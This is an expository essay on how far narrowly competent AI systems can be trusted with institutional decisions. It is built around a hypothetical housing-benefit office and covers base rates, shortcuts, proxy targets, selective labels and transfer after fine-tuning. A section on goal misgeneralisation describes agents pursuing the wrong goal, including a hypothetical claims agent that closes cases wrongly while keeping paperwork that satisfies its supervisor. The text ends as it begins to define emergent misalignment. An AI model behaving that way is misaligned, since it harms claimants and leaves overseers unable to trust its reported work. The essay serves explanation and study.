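# Trusting specialised AI systems with an institution's decisions: evidence, supervision and scope

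## What does it mean to trust a specialised system with an institution's decisions?

Many organisations use AI systems that do one kind of task well. A bank's system scores loan applications, a hospital's picks out suspicious areas on a scan, and a law firm's searches contracts for unusual clauses. Narrow competence is reliable performance that has been demonstrated only on one kind of task and under particular conditions. One question in AI governance, the study of how institutions and law should direct the use of AI, is how much authority such competence justifies. Computer scientists and philosophers were already arguing about this in the 1970s, over programs that played checkers or imitated a psychotherapist.

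Trusting a system with a decision means acting on its output without working the decision out again. An organisation can do this openly, by letting software send out refusals, or drift into it as staff gradually stop disagreeing with the software's recommendations.

### A housing-benefit office

A hypothetical city office pays housing benefit, which helps tenants on low incomes with their rent. Claimants send in a tenancy agreement, payslips, bank statements and proof of identity. The office has a tool that checks for missing documents and marks any names, dates or sums that don't match the claim form. Clerks who repeat its checks by hand seldom find a mistake.

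The office also has a backlog, and its manager proposes three more uses for the tool. It would flag claims for fraud investigation. It would refuse claims that fail its checks, with no clerk involved. It would also set the order in which the office handles waiting claims.

Each proposal would give the tool a different kind of decision to make, though it looks like a small extension because the tool would go on reading the same documents. A mismatch between a payslip and a form doesn't establish fraud, which depends on what the claimant intended. A changed shift or a careless landlord can produce the same mismatch. A refusal takes away rent money and needs a reason that the claimant can contest. Ordering the queue means deciding whether a tenant with an eviction hearing next week goes ahead of a family whose arrears have been growing for months.

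### Competence, remit and influence

A system's competence is what it does well. Its remit is the decisions and actions an organisation authorises it to take. Its influence is whatever it changes in practice, including decisions that people formally keep for themselves. The office's tool is competent at checking documents, and its remit is only to mark mismatches. Its influence reaches further, because a clerk who opens a file with four marks will probably read the rest of it with more suspicion.

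In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the authority to make them. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only the person elected has the power to do so. Moor argues that people can likewise delegate authority to a computer, but that the computer does not gain authority just by being able to make the decisions.

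Recent work on agents, meaning AI systems that use tools such as email, payments or code to take a series of actions towards a goal, builds the same separation into design. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user. It follows one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through five levels of autonomy. The model's capability stays the same and only the user's role changes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates each agent once for what it can do and once for the autonomy its organisation allows. The capability rating limits how high the autonomy rating can be but does not determine it, so an organisation can keep a very able agent under close control. Most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, which are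 standard sets of test tasks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). These benchmarks measure how well an agent performs, but not how much it involves its user.

Influence is harder to control than remit, because no document grants it. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only worked out which 20% of employees have the least seniority. Nobody gave the computer a remit over jobs, but the announcement shifts responsibility for the layoff onto it. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had described the result in a 1972 passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes. He argued that if no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it.

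A system that is called advisory can therefore still affect how an institution treats people. A fraud flag in the benefit office would not impose a penalty, but it would determine whose bank statements an investigator reads, and perhaps whose payment is delayed during the investigation.

### What a test establishes

The office bases its confidence in its tool on a test, and a test covers less than people tend to assume. In training, a developer gives a model many examples with the right answers, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The developer then tests the model on examples kept out of the training and counts the errors. The system's validated scope is the set of tasks, people and conditions that such tests have covered.

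Suppose the test files in the benefit office were scans of paper documents, mostly from tenants with regular wages and commercial landlords. The city then lets claimants send photographs from their phones, and more of them now do casual work for cash. The task is the same, but the cases have changed. A difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use is called distribution shift. The old test can't show whether the tool will work on the photographs.

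Flagging fraud differs from the test in another way, because the task is new even if the documents are familiar. A low error rate at matching payslips to forms is almost no evidence of how well the system will flag fraud. The office also has no record of who committed fraud, only of whom investigators caught. That record is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the institution cares about, and a model trained on it learns to predict who gets caught.

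Competence is easier to establish in some tasks than in others. Moor distinguished decisions under clear standards, where each one turns out right or wrong, from decisions under fuzzy standards, where people cannot easily classify them. A bettor who keeps picking winning horses shows competence through that record, even without a theory of horse racing. A professor's grades provide no such record, so anyone assessing the professor has to look at the reasons for individual grades. Moor's computing example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections by applying more than 200 hand-written rules. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Experts disagree with one another about treatment, so that figure is an imperfect measure of MYCIN's competence. But MYCIN could also show a doctor how it had reached its conclusion,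 because its explanations came from the same rules that produced the advice. The language models that offices now buy provide weaker evidence of this kind, because their stated reasons are also generated text and may not describe how they arrived at their answers.

Like the horse race, document checking is a verifiable task, or nearly one, because a second clerk can look at the payslip and see whether the tool was right. A clerk can't check the order of the queue this way, because there is nowhere to look up the right order.

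### Three kinds of system

How widely a test's results apply also depends on the type of system. The benefit office's tool is a single-purpose predictor, which takes input in a fixed form and returns one kind of score or label. It cannot write a refusal letter or comment on a claimant's health, and it decides matters outside its validated scope only if a person puts its output to a new use.

General-purpose models, such as large language models, attempt many kinds of task rather than one. Developers often train one further for a single field, for example on benefit law and past appeal decisions. The resulting model is trained and tested for that field, but it will still attempt tasks outside it. If a clerk asks whether a claimant seems honest, the model will answer as fluently as it does on the law.

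Other organisations use an unmodified general-purpose model because it is strong in some fields that matter to them. Such a model might write excellent software but misread a rent schedule. These organisations have to test the model on their own work to find out which tasks it can do well, because it has no field of specialisation to indicate this in advance.

Uneven ability by itself is not new. Moor described DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It was an expert on certain families of molecules, even compared with the best humans, but a novice or worse in most of chemistry. People were unlikely to mistake DENDRAL for a chemist, because it could not produce a plausible paragraph about the rest of the field.

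### What institutional judgement involves

Institutional judgement means making decisions for an organisation when aims conflict, outcomes are hard to measure, exceptions matter and somebody must give reasons. Ordering the queue in the benefit office involves all four. Helping the tenant who has a hearing first delays the family in arrears, nobody will see what would have happened under a different order, and the people at the back are entitled to ask why they are there.

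Junior staff do a great deal of this work. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied public employees who deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion over how they treat them, such as teachers, police officers, judges and welfare workers. Lipsky argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Even clerks in welfare and public housing offices had discretion, despite detailed rules and fairly close supervision. This was partly because welfare regulations were so long, contradictory and often revised that clerks could only apply them selectively. Lipsky thought discretion would be hard to remove, because some situations are too complicated for a set of instructions and because the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*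 (2021) attributes part of the difficulty of removing discretion to ambiguous and conflicting policy goals, which leave officials to work out what to do in each case. It also notes that the wish to reduce individual discretion is a strong motive for governments to adopt algorithms.

Staff can use discretion to help or harm the people their institution serves. Hospitals of the US Veterans Administration could once treat only inpatients, with an exception for people about to be admitted. Lipsky inferred that doctors were using the exception for patients who needed care but did not need to be admitted. When the administration began to permit outpatient treatment, the number of patients under the old exception at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months. Staff at the Boston Housing Authority used their discretion against a 1968 plan for racial integration, which limited applicants' offers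 to the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, other applicants' files went missing, and project managers failed to report vacancies. The plan did not work. The doctors and the Boston staff would look much alike in an office's records because both departed from a rule, so a developer who trained a system on such records would have trouble telling it which departures to copy.

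In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Scientific American, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith locates the problem in the decision-maker. He calls what AI systems do reckoning: they manipulate the representations they receive as input. Judgment, in his sense, requires a commitment to the world behind the representations. In one of his examples, a person who seemed to see a coffee cup leap two inches into the air would suspect a blink or a jostled desk before believing it. Likewise, a clerk who saw every claim from one building fail on the same morning would go and check the scanner. Smith also gives the example of a child who has let something terrible happen and protests that they followed every instruction. He writes that "not everything that is important can be said," so no list of instructions would have been enough.

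Smith took reckoning seriously. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes a book on the same theme in which he expected AI to be about as consequential as the Scientific Revolution. But an organisation cannot use the distinction between reckoning and judgment to sort its tasks. Many clerks never check the scanner, and a system with no commitment to anything might still detect the strange pattern if its developer had included a test for it. The office can use Smith's idea to check whether anyone or anything in the process would notice that the inputs had stopped describing the world.

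Weizenbaum wanted a firmer limit. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, sometimes correct ones, but held that people should not give them such tasks because the decisions would rest on bases that no human being should accept. He argued that a computer acquires its knowledge through a different experience of the world, which leaves its intelligence alien to a certain range of human affairs. This argument did not assume that computers would remain weak, and in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence they might attain. Another line from the book, quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, is more cautious: people "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", since they have no way of making computers wise. The word "now" implies that progress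 could lift this limit, whereas the argument from alienness would apply however capable computers became.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, rejected the argument from alienness in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). McCarthy pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind experience the world very differently, yet form a view of it surprisingly like everyone else's. Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. An informed outsider can decide well, and a computer that never catches an infection may make very good decisions about infections. Moor held that evidence should settle what a computer can do competently, and that the only permanent prohibition should be on computers deciding what people's basic goals and values are, or how to rank them.

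That leaves a great deal for computers to do, and it is the most usable of these positions as a rule for setting remits. But Lipsky's evidence makes it harder to apply than it looks. If policy takes shape in thousands of small decisions at the counter, the council cannot finish ranking the city's aims before the office opens. A tool that orders the queue will rank eviction against arrears in every case, whether or not anyone has specified how.

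### Routine and inconsistency

This may give the people who currently decide too much credit. Lipsky recognised that much of what passes for judgement in a large office is routine. Caseloads are too heavy for individual attention, so workers sort people into types and process them in bulk, at best fairly and at worst by stereotype. Some jobs, such as handling gun permit applications, involve little discretion.

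Where people do use judgement, they often disagree. *Noise*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. In a talk reported by The Conversation, Kahneman, a psychologist, called noise "the variability where you don't want it". A defendant should not get a longer sentence because of which judge was free that day. The timing of exceptions also varies. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models front-line staff as having a limited number of overrides to use against an official priority list, and finds that actual overrides peak on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Using overrides early may be reasonable for the caseworker, but it is hard to justify to someone whose case comes up later in the week. Together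 with the evidence that simple statistical rules often predict better than experts do, these inconsistencies make a serious case for giving systems more of the work.

This argument supports only systems that are in fact more consistent, and an organisation has to check that they are. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested off-the-shelf language models on prioritising people for homelessness services. The models were inconsistent unless they were given explicit information about risk, and they were poor at predicting staff's actual allocations. The inconsistency is the more damaging result, because disagreeing with staff counts against a model only if the staff were right, and the staff in Boston were not.

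A consistent system repeats its mistakes. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes Alkhatib and Bernstein's contrast between officials and "street-level algorithms". An official can reconsider what a rule is for before deciding a novel case, whereas an algorithm decides anyway and is corrected later, through new data, after the person concerned has had the result. In the benefit office, the argument from routine therefore supports automating claims that really are routine. Someone still has to identify those claims, but under the manager's proposals the tool would read every claim first.

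## Why can a system that works in one setting fail in another?

A manager at a benefit office may want to rely on a tool for fraud flags, refusals and the queue because it passed a test. Test results can fail to carry over to a new setting for several reasons. The mix of cases may change, or the test may have been unable to distinguish a sound model from one that was right for bad reasons. The model may also have been predicting something other than what the institution wanted to know. The office needs to know which of these problems it faces, because more data fixes only some of them.

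### Changed base rates

A base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases in which the thing a system looks for is really there. Suppose a developer builds the office a fraud flag and tests it on claims that investigators already found suspicious, 20% of which were fraudulent. The flag catches 90% of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the honest ones alone (its specificity). The office then runs it on every claim that comes in, and only 2% of those are fraudulent. For every 1,000 claims, the results are:

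| | Test claims (20% fraudulent) | All incoming claims (2% fraudulent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Flags that are right | 180 of 260, about 69% | 18 of 116, about 16% |

The flag is as good as before at recognising a fraudulent claim or an honest one, but there are now far more honest claims for it to get wrong. The share of flags that are right is called precision. If p is the base rate, then:

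precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The office cannot see the drop in precision from overall accuracy, which is 90% in both columns. A tool that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on the incoming claims. To get precision back to 69%, the tool would have to cut its false alarms from 100 to about 8 per 1,000 honest claims.

People can rarely check this textbook formula against a real system, because they don't know which of the system's alarms are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) could check it in *Prevalence Determines Precision* because official calendars showed which announcements were real. Their detector scanned the price of futures on the S&P 500 share index for sudden moves and took each one as a sign of an economic announcement. On the Federal Reserve's meeting days, none of its detections were false, and none could have been, since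 every one of those days had an announcement. On the first Friday of each month, when the jobs report usually comes out, 9% of its detections were false. On days when the monthly inflation figure might appear, about a tenth of which had a release, 81.7% were false.

On the possible inflation days, the detector was right 18.3% of the time. The formula had predicted 17.7%, while averaging the first two results would have predicted 95.5%. Prices drift past the detector's seemingly strict threshold by chance in about 36% of quiet periods. Tests could not reveal this when nearly all the test days had announcements.

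The detector's sensitivity also varied. By the paper's counts, it caught 90% of the Federal Reserve's announcements but about two-thirds of the inflation releases. The formula came close because Huang and colleagues gave it the sensitivity for each group of days. An office that puts the sensitivity from an old test into the formula assumes it hasn't changed.

A real housing benefit tool in Britain had a similar fall in precision. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) adopted it after a pilot in which 64% of the cases it marked as high risk involved payments of the wrong amount. According to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the figure was between 34% and 37% in the next three years. A lower base rate could have caused the drop, but the programme also changed. The DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch*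 (2020) describes a pilot in 16 councils that reviewed high-risk and medium-risk cases, followed by a national programme for the 200,000 cases with the highest scores. The published figures do not separate these explanations.

Base rates are also hard to know in advance. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) records that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 under another DWP programme were incorrect, when the department had expected 24%.

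An office with a fair estimate of the new base rate can correct its system's scores. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined the calibration of medical image classifiers. A system is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 70% of the cases it scores at 70% turn out positive. Calibration got worse as prevalence in use moved away from prevalence in development, and cut-off points tuned on the development data were no longer suitable. Adjusting the scores for the new prevalence restored good calibration, even when the estimate of prevalence was somewhat off. The benefit office could make its own estimate by having clerks investigate a random sample of claims. After the correction, a flagged claim would score about 16% rather than 69%. The new score would be accurate, but it would not make it any easier to tell which flagged tenants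 were honest.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Models can also reach correct answers in a test by relying on a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no dependable connection to it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, so it was a good clue in the training pictures, but it would be missing from pictures of patients whom no doctor had yet examined.

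Any model trained to do well on those pictures would tend to use the ink. The paper is mainly about a less visible problem, underspecification, in which one training procedure can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data. Testing on that data gives no reason to prefer one model over another, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

The paper's simplest illustration is an epidemic in its first weeks. In the standard model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each carrier infects per day and D is the number of days a carrier stays infectious. Forecasters can estimate only this difference from early data. The rate is 0.2 if β is 0.3 and D is ten days, and also if β is 0.7 and D is two days, so either pair fits the same early figures. But the first pair implies a peak with about 30% of the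 population infected at once, and the second a peak of less than 5%.

D'Amour and colleagues then tested for the same effect in working systems. They trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting numbers for training. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged images.

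They found a medical example of this in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The models differed only in the random start of their final stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that bought one of the two could not have learned from the standard test report how well calibrated it would be on the new camera.

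The benefit office has the same problem with claimants' phone photographs. If the supplier retrains the tool and reports an unchanged score on scanned documents, the new version may still handle photographs differently from the old one. A test on photographs would show any difference. Repeating the original training is not enough to fix the problem, because *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that ordinary training cannot guarantee performance in new conditions and that developers need to add information specific to the task. For this tool, that could be a set of labelled photographs, or a requirement that the same payslip get the same result however the claimant copies it.

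### Proxies

A model may also predict its target accurately even though the target is a poor measure of what the institution wants. A well-documented case is a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the score at a large academic hospital, with a main sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They compared each patient's score with that patient's health and medical costs in the year the score was meant to predict.

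The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

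The score did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of costs understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' differing treatment of patients may all contribute to the difference in costs.

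This failure was already present on the day of the test, so a change of setting did not cause it. The test compared the score with costs and so could not detect the failure. The hospital wrongly assumed that a system good at predicting spending was also good at recognising need.

The researchers also trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The three models performed fairly similarly on ordinary measures, so a hospital would not have learned from those measures how much the choice of target mattered. Doctors who reviewed the flagged patients corrected only a small part of the bias.

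The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the prediction target to a mixture of health and cost, with the rest of the system unchanged, cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Selective labels and omitted payoffs

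The benefit office's fraud records are a proxy, and they are also incomplete because investigators looked at only some of the claims. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem in a study of bail. US judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Records show what released defendants did but can't show what the jailed ones would have done.

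Suppose judges release defendants with a certain criminal record only when relatives come to court to vouch for them, and the case files do not mention the relatives. Most of those released stay out of trouble, so a model trained on the files learns that people with this record are safe to release. It then recommends releasing all of them, including those whom nobody vouched for. Held-out test data would not expose the mistake, because they come from the same judges and also leave out the defendants who were not released.

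Kleinberg and colleagues got round the problem by using differences in strictness between judges. Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so the researchers could use lenient judges' records to see what happens to some of the defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed. In one simulation, following the algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

A simpler remedy for the benefit office is to investigate some claims at random, including ones that look ordinary. These checks take staff time and put some honest tenants through an investigation, but without them the office would not learn about kinds of fraud that its investigators do not already look for.

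Even complete records would leave a second problem, omitted payoffs, which are aims of the decision that the model's predicted outcome doesn't capture. A judge may care more about violent offences than about other crimes, or may care about racial disparities in who goes to jail. A model that predicts only whether someone will be arrested takes no account of either. Kleinberg and colleagues were able to check several such aims because they could count them, and found that the gains remained.

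The British housing benefit tool shows what can happen when the measure of success is chosen less carefully. The Guardian reports that in 2021-22, full reviews of the claims it flagged saved £2.71 for every pound spent, so by that measure the tool was a success. But about two-thirds of the claims it flagged over three years were legitimate, and more than 200,000 people went through an unnecessary review. The savings figure accounts for officials' time but not tenants' time. A council could reasonably decide that the money did or did not justify the reviews, and it would still have to make that decision if the tool were more accurate.

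### Goal misgeneralisation

Agents act as well as predict, so they can fail in another way. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. In a new setting, the trained agent may remain capable but work towards something other than the intended goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

The standard example is a video game in which the agent earns a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin is at the end of the level. When the researchers move it, the agent still runs skilfully to the end of the level without collecting it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says the agent had learned to "go to the end of the level". In training this was almost the same as collecting the coin, so the rewards did not distinguish between the two.

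Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, in which the agent would blunder into obstacles. They produced it in agents trained on games designed to make skills carry over to new levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave examples from several other kinds of deep learning system and stressed that the fault can appear even when the developer has specified the goal correctly. The reward for the coin was correct, whereas the developer of the hospital score had chosen the wrong target.

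Suppose a developer trains an agent for the benefit office on simulated claims and rewards it for settling each one correctly. In the simulation, every correctly settled claim ends up closed, so the agent may learn to close claims rather than to settle them correctly. In real use, some claims should stay open until a tribunal rules, but the agent might close them efficiently, with the paperwork in order. A supervisor who judged the agent by its paperwork would not notice the mistake.

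Making a system more capable does not necessarily help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that scores those results. If the scoring is wrong, better predictions let the agent reach the wrong result more reliably.

Later work has focused on how training could prevent the problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the problem arises only if the training environment is not varied enough or contains a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not in use. Langosco and colleagues had already found that more varied training can reduce it. But variety may not be enough if cases where the proxy and the goal differ are rare. If the coin is somewhere other than the end in one training level out of 1,000,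 an agent that always runs to the end still collects 99.9% of the coins, so training for a high average reward would do little to change its behaviour.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a different training objective, which is to minimise an agent's worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between what the agent achieves in a level and the best that any agent could achieve there. The agent that runs to the end has the largest possible regret in the one unusual level, so training to minimise the worst regret has to take that level into account. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist after training that approximately maximises average reward, but not after training that achieves the lowest worst-case regret. In tests on simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than the standard method, though they did not always find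 the solution with the lowest worst-case regret. The approach also requires the unusual level to be somewhere in the training environment, so it would not help if the developer had never thought to include tribunals.

### Can more data and larger models close these gaps?

Developers can reasonably reply that wider training data should leave fewer unfamiliar cases for models to fail on, and that larger models should make better use of that data. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence for this when they repeated their image experiment with a larger classifier that had first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. Its accuracy on the pixelated images was 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller classifier. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, its accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 25.9%.

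Identically trained copies of the larger classifiers still differed by about 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and by up to 1.9 points on damaged images. These models date from 2020 and have been replaced by far larger ones, so the figures are a poor guide to today's gap. They do show that a rising average does not establish that any particular copy is dependable, so the buyer of a new model still has to test the copy it will use.

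The case for more data is weakest when the system predicts the wrong target. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should use all the data they have, because helpful information improves a prediction and useless information drops out. This rule is sensible for predicting the target. But suppose a score meant to show who needs help is built to predict medical cost, and the developer adds data on how far patients live from a clinic. Sick people who live far away may get less care and cost less, so the new data would improve the cost prediction by lowering their scores. The score would then do better in testing but be a worse guide to who needs help.

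More data therefore helps with changed base rates, and a modest random sample from the new setting may be enough. More data can also reduce underspecification and goal misgeneralisation if it covers the conditions in which good and bad models behave differently, though for agents the training objective matters too. Correcting for selective labels requires outcomes that the institution has never recorded, so it has to change its practices to collect them, for instance by investigating claims at random. Proxies and omitted payoffs come from the choice of objective. Data can show that the objective was bad, as the hospital's health records did, but somebody has to choose a better one.

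That decision comes before most of the technical work. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed 774 AI cases, 261 of them involving harm. They argue that some ideas for AI systems are "doomed before the first line of code is written" because they need better performance than the available data can support. One of their examples is an early-stage idea for a system that would approve or deny benefit applications by inferring fraud from credit reports and social media. Many of the harmful cases came from databases that collect incidents, so the analysis can't establish how common such flawed ideas are. But it does suggest that before the city collects more files to train the benefit office's fraud flag, it has to decide whether it wants to find deliberate deception or any overpayment, including those its own clerks caused.

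## Does training on one kind of task change how a model behaves on others?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general-purpose model for the city's benefit office, which means continuing the finished model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The model could already draft letters, add up arrears and summarise a doctor's note, and clerks will probably keep using it for those jobs. Fine-tuning adjusts the same internal numbers that these abilities depend on, so it can improve or damage them. It can also change the model's conduct, such as whether it deceives people or gives dangerous advice. In experiments so far, skill carries over mainly to similar tasks, and not always to those, but bad conduct can spread to subjects the training didn't cover.

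### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one against a known solution or, if the answer is code, runs it against tests. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely.

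In one common version, the training signal for an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

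This method needs an answer key, which doesn't exist for a task like writing a letter to a tenant. For open-ended work, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on people's preferences between answers. The reward model scores each whole response, and that score replaces the 1 or 0.

### Where skill carries over

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models with their predecessors from before reinforcement learning. The benchmarks covered maths, code and "knowledge-intensive" work such as law, finance and medicine. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own fields, and one coding model gained 30 points on code while losing 23 on everything else. Models trained on maths, code or both gained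 11.08 points on maths and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-intensive tests.

These models differed in many other ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on maths, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive problems. None of the copies improved significantly on the other two areas combined, and the maths and code copies got significantly worse there. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved at maths but got worse in its own area. Hu and colleagues suggest that maths and code share a step-by-step structure, while law, finance and medicine have no common structure. One existing model trained on finance fits this account. A benefit office could easily assume that it would be good at checking statements against tables, but its accuracy on that task fell from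 64% to 48%.

Even between maths and code, training on one doesn't always improve the other. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on a game of combining given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Its score on the game rose from 1% to 77%, while its average on two coding tests fell from 67.46% to 29.59%. A version already trained to follow instructions lost only about two points on the coding tests after the same training. Training on maths, code and puzzles together gave the best overall average, 56.57%, but a puzzle score of 49.73%, compared with 61.98% after training on puzzles alone.

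Some of these lower scores may not reflect lost skill. Li and colleagues trained the instruction-following version on logic puzzles using one template, the fixed wording that surrounds each question. It then scored 73.2% on a standard maths test with that template and 1.8% with another, so it could still do the maths but rarely answered correctly in the new format. An office whose software adds its own wording around questions should test the model inside that software.

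A more recent experiment found much broader transfer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, started from a model with 4 billion parameters that had not yet trained as a chat assistant. They varied the source of 5,000 training questions and the kind of reward, and kept the rest of the recipe the same. Here are four of their runs, with scores in per cent:

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) |
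|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths questions, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths questions, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| General questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat questions, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training a model on chat improved its maths score almost as much as training it on maths did. Across the eight reinforcement-learning runs, final maths scores ranged from 77.6% to 81.0%, while final open-ended scores ranged from 29.9% to 61.2%. A model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

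This result conflicts less with Hu and colleagues' than it seems to. Yin and colleagues began with an unpolished model, which had more room to improve at everything, and they did not test law, finance or medicine. On the one test of graduate-level science, the model trained on maths with an answer checker did not improve. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so their exact figures won't apply to those. But both are evidence that a rise in maths and coding scores is a poor guide to how good a model is at less structured work.

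### What an open-ended benchmark measures

The last column of the table shows how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answers on AlpacaEval, which is not a measure of the tested model's judgement. The judge compares two answers to the same request, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, adjusted for length. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge model, the best score fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, but the ranking of the three models they re-judged stayed broadly the same. The benchmark can therefore show which of two models writes answers that a judge prefers, but the percentage depends heavily on the judge.

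An answer that judges prefer can still be a bad decision. On a benchmark that scores answers by preference, the judge has no case file to check the answer against, and nobody's rent money depends on it. A letter refusing benefit might be clear, polite and thorough but rest on a misreading of the tenancy agreement. The benchmark is reasonable evidence for letting the model draft letters. It provides very little evidence about whether the model should decide which claims to handle first, because the office has to weigh one tenant's claim against another's and is accountable for the result.

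### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many subjects that appears after a model trains on a narrow set of flawed examples. The training changes how the model answers questions unrelated to its task, whereas in goal misgeneralisation an agent pursues the wrong goal in a new setting.

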